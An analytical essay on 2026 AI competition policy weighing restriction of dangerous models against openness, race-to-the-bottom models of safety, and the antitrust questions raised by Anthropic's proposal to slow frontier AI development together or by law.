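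### Which facts favour restriction and which favour openness

The time a restriction gives defenders depends on how far open models lag behind. Suppose software contains 10,000 serious flaws that a restricted model can find, and its approved users repair 1,000 a month. If an open model with the same skill appears after six months, attackers will have 4,000 flaws left to exploit, compared with 8,000 if it appears after two. Safety and competition conflict most when the lag is long, because restriction is then more useful but open models are a weaker check on the leading companies. When the lag is short, restriction achieves little and open models hold prices down well.

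How quickly people can defend against a danger matters just as much. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a country can't protect its population against a new disease that quickly. The case for restricting a model, perhaps indefinitely, is therefore stronger if it could help someone make a biological weapon than if it finds software flaws.

Giving more defenders access helps with both problems, because more organisations can make repairs and fewer are at a disadvantage. It also creates more accounts to steal. If each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. But the developer can close a stolen account as soon as it notices the theft, whereas it can't recall published weights.

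The case for openness is stronger when models with the same dangerous skill are already on sale, as they seem to have been in June. Withholding one more model then does little to hinder attackers but still deprives customers of some benefit. The case is also stronger when one or two companies, or officials using secret criteria, decide who gets access, because the people they exclude have no alternative. It is stronger, too, when defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. A small European bank that can't get Mythos might be safer with a good open model than with none.

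The 2026 evidence supports restricting AI abilities only while no public model has them. The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing show that a head start can be useful. The exclusion of European banks and the unexplained choice of 100 organisations show the problems that arise when nobody has to justify who gets access. A law could require companies and officials to publish their criteria, let rejected organisations appeal, and review each restriction every few months against what rival models can do.

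## The 2026 proposal to slow AI together, and the fight over an antitrust exemption

Restricting a finished model does not slow down work on the next one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to develop frontier models more slowly and asked the US government to let competitors coordinate part of the slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. Competition authorities usually treat an agreement among rivals to do less as a cartel. The argument for an exemption is that a company that slows down alone loses to one that doesn't.

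### Why competitors might cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

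Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s − Δ*, so overtaking is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth *s(1 − e)*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team values that success at *1 − e*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ/e*, so the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

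If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *1/(n + 1)*. With an enmity of 1, the winner's average safety equals this gap, so it is one third for two teams and one sixth for five. The table gives the average chance that the winner's AI is safe.

| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 50% | 20% |
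| Everybody's capability | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 58% | 33% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. To their surprise, so does better information, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is can tell how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

The percentages depend heavily on the range of capabilities. With a range of 0 to 1, a team that takes no precautions can make up for almost any lack of skill. Doubling the range makes the race safer by exactly as much as halving the enmity does. The race also has a single finish line and no customers, courts or regulators.

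For anyone worried about monopoly, the model's most important omission is misuse by the winner. In the model, a team that builds a safe AI has succeeded, even if it then uses that AI to take over a country. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise encouraging teams to merge, since a lone team has nobody to race and can take every precaution.

Allowing for misuse can reverse this advice. Suppose a close competitor would limit the chance that the winner abuses its power to 10 per cent. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of avoiding both an accident and abuse is 1/3 × 0.9, or 30 per cent. A merged team does better unless its chance of abusing its unchecked power is above 70 per cent. At half the enmity, two teams reach 52.5 per cent, so merging is worse if the lone team's chance of abuse is above 47.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but someone who mainly fears accidents has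 reason to want fewer developers than someone who mainly fears a seizure of power.

Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Goldstein and Salib welcome such short leads because they keep prices down, but in the race model short leads make the leader careless.

### When competition pays for safety

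Competition can also lead companies to invest more in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

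A numerical example using Tsoy's equations shows why. Two agencies sell fairly similar trips, and each has costs of $40 per booking and earns $57.6 million. If one prevents enough accidents to cut its costs to $35 per booking, its profit rises by $13.5 million and the other's falls by $3.2 million, because some customers switch. The first agency would therefore pay up to $13.5 million for safety that raises their combined profit by only about $10 million.

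The two models differ mainly in who bears the harm of an accident. In Tsoy's model, accidents are small and frequent and the business that causes them bears the loss, while in Armstrong's, a disaster harms everyone and finishing first is worth almost any risk. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Frontier companies are also in the position of Tsoy's provider, which Tsoy finds may invest too little because the businesses it supplies keep part of the benefit. So competition could easily make a travel agency more careful with its chatbot without making the developer of the underlying model any more careful about autonomous hacking.

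Anthropic's safety policy changed as the race model would predict. The policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, the leader also uses its lead to be safer. But one company's policy is weak evidence, and in November Anthropic delayed its next AI model while Google was releasing strong new ones, which the race model would not predict.

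### Amodei's "narrow waiver"

The request to cooperate predated the July attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits. In June 2026 its research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

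According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, much as supervisors have offices inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into a certain share of test systems on its own would have to pass agreed checks before its developer went any further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, authoritarian governments would eventually join, under a system of inspections.

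The second step was the legally difficult one. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. But the proposal went beyond conversations, and such a waiver would not obviously cover an agreement to limit computing power, the part that would slow AI development.

### Ferguson, Cohere and the subscribers

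FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. He did not name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, but he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out. Mondaq quotes a shorter version of his view, that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

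Ferguson's objection is strongest against combining regulation with an antitrust exemption, and weaker against either measure alone. If regulation makes entry expensive and an exemption lets the existing companies stop competing with each other, customers lose the protection of competition from both new and existing companies.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the same complaint from a competitor's position. He wrote that if AI really is the most consequential technology in history, "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write its rules. Cohere has an obvious interest in the matter, but his point holds regardless, because the companies in the group would be deciding how soon those outside it could expect to face competition.

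Others thought the waiver was unnecessary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need permission to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that the antitrust laws don't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Both men were referring to talks and technical work, and neither claimed that the companies could lawfully agree to delay releasing their models.

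On 21 September a group of customers took the dispute to court. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because companies don't break the law merely by acting alike or saying similar things in public. Their lawyers can ask Lehane about his remark on weeks of joint work. But he also asked the government for permission to coordinate, so he probably doesn't think he has already done so.

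The suit also shows why the companies might want more than supportive statements from officials. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost each of 10 million subscribers one monthly fee of $20, the companies would owe $600 million, and no official could cancel the debt. The customers would first have to show what the companies would otherwise have released and when, which would be very difficult.

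### The Sherman Act and the engineers' defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements as illegal whatever their effects, including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

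The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development together as a restriction of output, in which case a safety argument is unlikely to succeed as a defense. The firm contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company keeps its own timetable, which is much easier to defend.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges dangerous, which is essentially Armstrong's argument about a race to the bottom. The Court rejected this defence. It held that courts applying the rule of reason must decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses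 competition, and that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them thinks this ruling arguably prevents officials and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The expert also doubts that they should, because if safety can justify a cartel, so can any other popular social goal.

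But the Court also said that an industry with a good argument against competition should take it to Congress, which can grant an exemption. So the part of Amodei's request that Ferguson found most suspicious is also the legally proper way to seek one.

### Threat sharing, common tests and agreed delays

Most of the public argument lumped together kinds of cooperation that carry very different legal risks.

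| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk | Main source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | Warning other developers about a new way around safeguards | Low | Companies may also reveal prices, costs or release plans |
| Common tests | Checking each other's models against an agreed standard | Low to medium | The standard may keep competitors out |
| Agreed delays | All companies postpone training together | High | The delay itself limits what customers can buy |

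Threat sharing is the most clearly permitted form of cooperation. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies that properly exchange technical information about cyberattacks are unlikely to face antitrust problems. They meant information such as malware signatures and defenses, not prices, output or business plans. A warning about a jailbreak is similar. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement.

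Shared tests carry little legal risk as long as they only produce information, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The risk grows when a company must pass the test to stay in business. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving competing plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a manufacturer of plastic conduit keep the damages it had won from one of the steel makers. An AI standard that only closed models could pass, for example because it required developers to be able to withdraw a model, would exclude open-weight developers just as effectively, though the safety concern behind it might be valid.

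Shared tests would let every company see exactly how far ahead its competitors were, and in the race model this makes companies take more risks. Antitrust law also discourages companies from discussing their future products, though for a different reason. Companies would do better, then, to exchange results about dangers and defences than results about general skill.

Agreed delays are the hardest to defend under antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how one might work. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume only after the danger has been analysed and precautions are in place. The scheme would be pointless if the other developers carried on, but their pause creates the antitrust problem. A company would be holding back a product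 because a competitor's model had failed a test, even though its own had not.

The Justice Department can reduce the uncertainty with a business review letter. Companies describe a plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, said that anyone at a frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Bloomberg reported that the department was considering new guidance on AI safety. A letter can reassure a company and influence a judge, but states and subscribers can still sue. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project pay only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit.

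Most of the Chamber's experts wanted guidance rather than an exemption. Some feared that Congress would write a rigid law that technology would soon make obsolete. One expected a "slippery slope" if there was neither an exemption nor guidance. Another rejected the question, arguing that the leading developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to act safely. This expert wanted safety rules imposed in advance.

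The experts are probably right about threat sharing and common tests, which need little more than a prompt letter from officials. An agreed delay needs more than guidance, because officials can promise not to sue over it but can't make it legal.

### The White House accord and a "FINRA for AI"

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Because each company mainly promises to supervise itself, the accord creates little antitrust risk but also does little to slow the race. A company that spends more on controls has no assurance that the other five will do the same.

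A more ambitious idea was a standards body for the industry. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported one. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Sacks said in August, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), that the body would not really be self-regulating. He expected it to report to the government and to test and approve models before release.

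David Sacks compared Dario Amodei's proposal to the DMV, the American driver licensing office. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his argument that models would wait in long lines for approval while Chinese developers carried on.

Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, but a supervised body would solve part of the antitrust problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because a federal agency had the power to review them. Brokers had used their own rules for generations to charge every customer the same fee, and the practice ended that year only because the agency had decided to abolish it. An AI body with the same protection could set safety rules that its members couldn't lawfully agree on by themselves, but it could also set rules that restrict competition,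 as the brokers did.

### The texts of 30 November

By the end of November Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for Congress, none of which is an antitrust exemption. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them:

- Developers must assess risks before they release a model, and also before they train a new frontier model or use one internally. They must publish serious incidents.
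- Government agencies or approved third parties must test and audit the models, and officials may block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators must have access like an employee's.
- A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The agency in charge may extend the wait.
- Officials may stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

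Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

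The waiting period is the most original of the five principles. Researchers can still work with the previous model during the wait, so if the new model would make them *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W(1 − 1/s)* days. A 75-day wait causes a delay of only 15 days if the new model speeds up research by a quarter, about 38 days if it doubles the speed, and about 68 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect while AI is a modest help and a large effect when AI begins to improve itself quickly, as a speed limit should. By the same formula, Anthropic's present 14-day rule delays it by about three days per model at a speed-up of a quarter, a much smaller sacrifice than the six-week delay.

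Sacks replied by alleging regulatory capture. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The newspaper puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. According to Sacks, the low threshold would cover small companies, and even a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size would presumably have to meet every requirement. Such a start-up could not afford the fixed cost of the audits and reports.

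Anthropic's published proposal, by contrast, would exempt Sacks's start-up. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June 2026 framework would apply only to developers that pass 10²⁵ calculations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the lobbyists' draft leaves out the condition about money, Sacks is right, and Anthropic has been asking for one thing in public and another in private. That would be consistent with the earlier dispute over its draft bill on state laws. If the draft keeps the condition, his example is wrong. The EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ calculations to identify the models that get extra duties, so the figure itself is not suspicious.

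Fixed costs are a problem with audits, reports and resident evaluators, but not with the waiting period, which takes time rather than money. The waiting period also applies only to models that greatly advance on earlier ones. A follower would not have to wait, so it would catch up a little each time the leader did, and an incumbent that wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose that rule.

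Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive more than the proposed rules. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the company to a drugmaker that designs the approval process for its generic competitors and makes it too costly for them to pass. OhmyNews points out that the essay calling for a slowdown came just as Google's Gemini 4 models seemed to be overtaking Claude. A general pause does benefit a company that has fallen behind, but Anthropic paused first, without any assurance that Google would follow, and it could have made an insincere plea while giving up much less.

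### An agreed pace or a legal one?

The companies can slow down together either by agreeing on a pace among themselves, with an antitrust exemption to protect them, or by having Congress set a pace for all of them.

An exemption would make an agreement lawful but would not enforce it. In the race model, if all teams keep a promise to take full precautions, the leader wins safely and the second team gets *1 − e*. If the second team secretly cuts its safety to just below *1 − Δ*, it finishes first and can expect almost *1 − Δ*. Cheating therefore gains it *e − Δ*, the enmity minus the lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the gain is 0.8, most of the value of winning. The promise lasts only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Competitors who catch a cheat can do little except start racing again, while a government can impose fines or stop the training. When the lead is larger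 than the enmity, no team gains by cheating and the agreement is unnecessary.

Evaluators inside the companies would make cheating easier to spot under either system. But they may see less than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also expects that a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

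A law also binds companies that would rather not join. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a private agreement might well have left out one of the strongest competitors. The companies need no antitrust exemption to ask for a law, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Under a statutory waiting period they could still compete on price, products and everything else, while regular meetings to negotiate a delay would give them a chance to discuss those matters too.

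The drawback is that someone has to run it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei thinks hard about how to make AI behave but not at all about how to restrain the officials who could switch it off. The unexplained suspension of Anthropic's models in June makes this a practical concern. In his principles, Amodei asks for clear procedures before officials block a model, which would be an improvement. Those procedures would work best with published criteria and a quick appeal to a court. Without these safeguards, a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked for other reasons.

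People disagree about how soon such a law could start. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic rules before an international deal. It also thinks the US government could already make companies pace their work "with essentially no further preparation". That is plausible for a blunt order to stop a large training run, because there are few developers and they are well known. But a waiting period that depends on whether a model is "much more capable" needs tests that officials trust, and no such tests have been agreed on yet.

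Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", largely because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The same objection applies less strongly to Amodei's own speed limit. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If a 90-day wait applied to two model generations a year, and each new model would double the speed of research, American developers would lose 45 days per generation, or about three months a year. A lead of six to 12 months would then last two to four years. Chinese developers might catch up sooner if they found shortcuts. They might take longer if they learn partly by copying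 American models, because slowing American developers would then slow them too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the lead. If those controls work, the United States can keep the speed limit for longer. If they don't, the limit would need a treaty with China within a few years.
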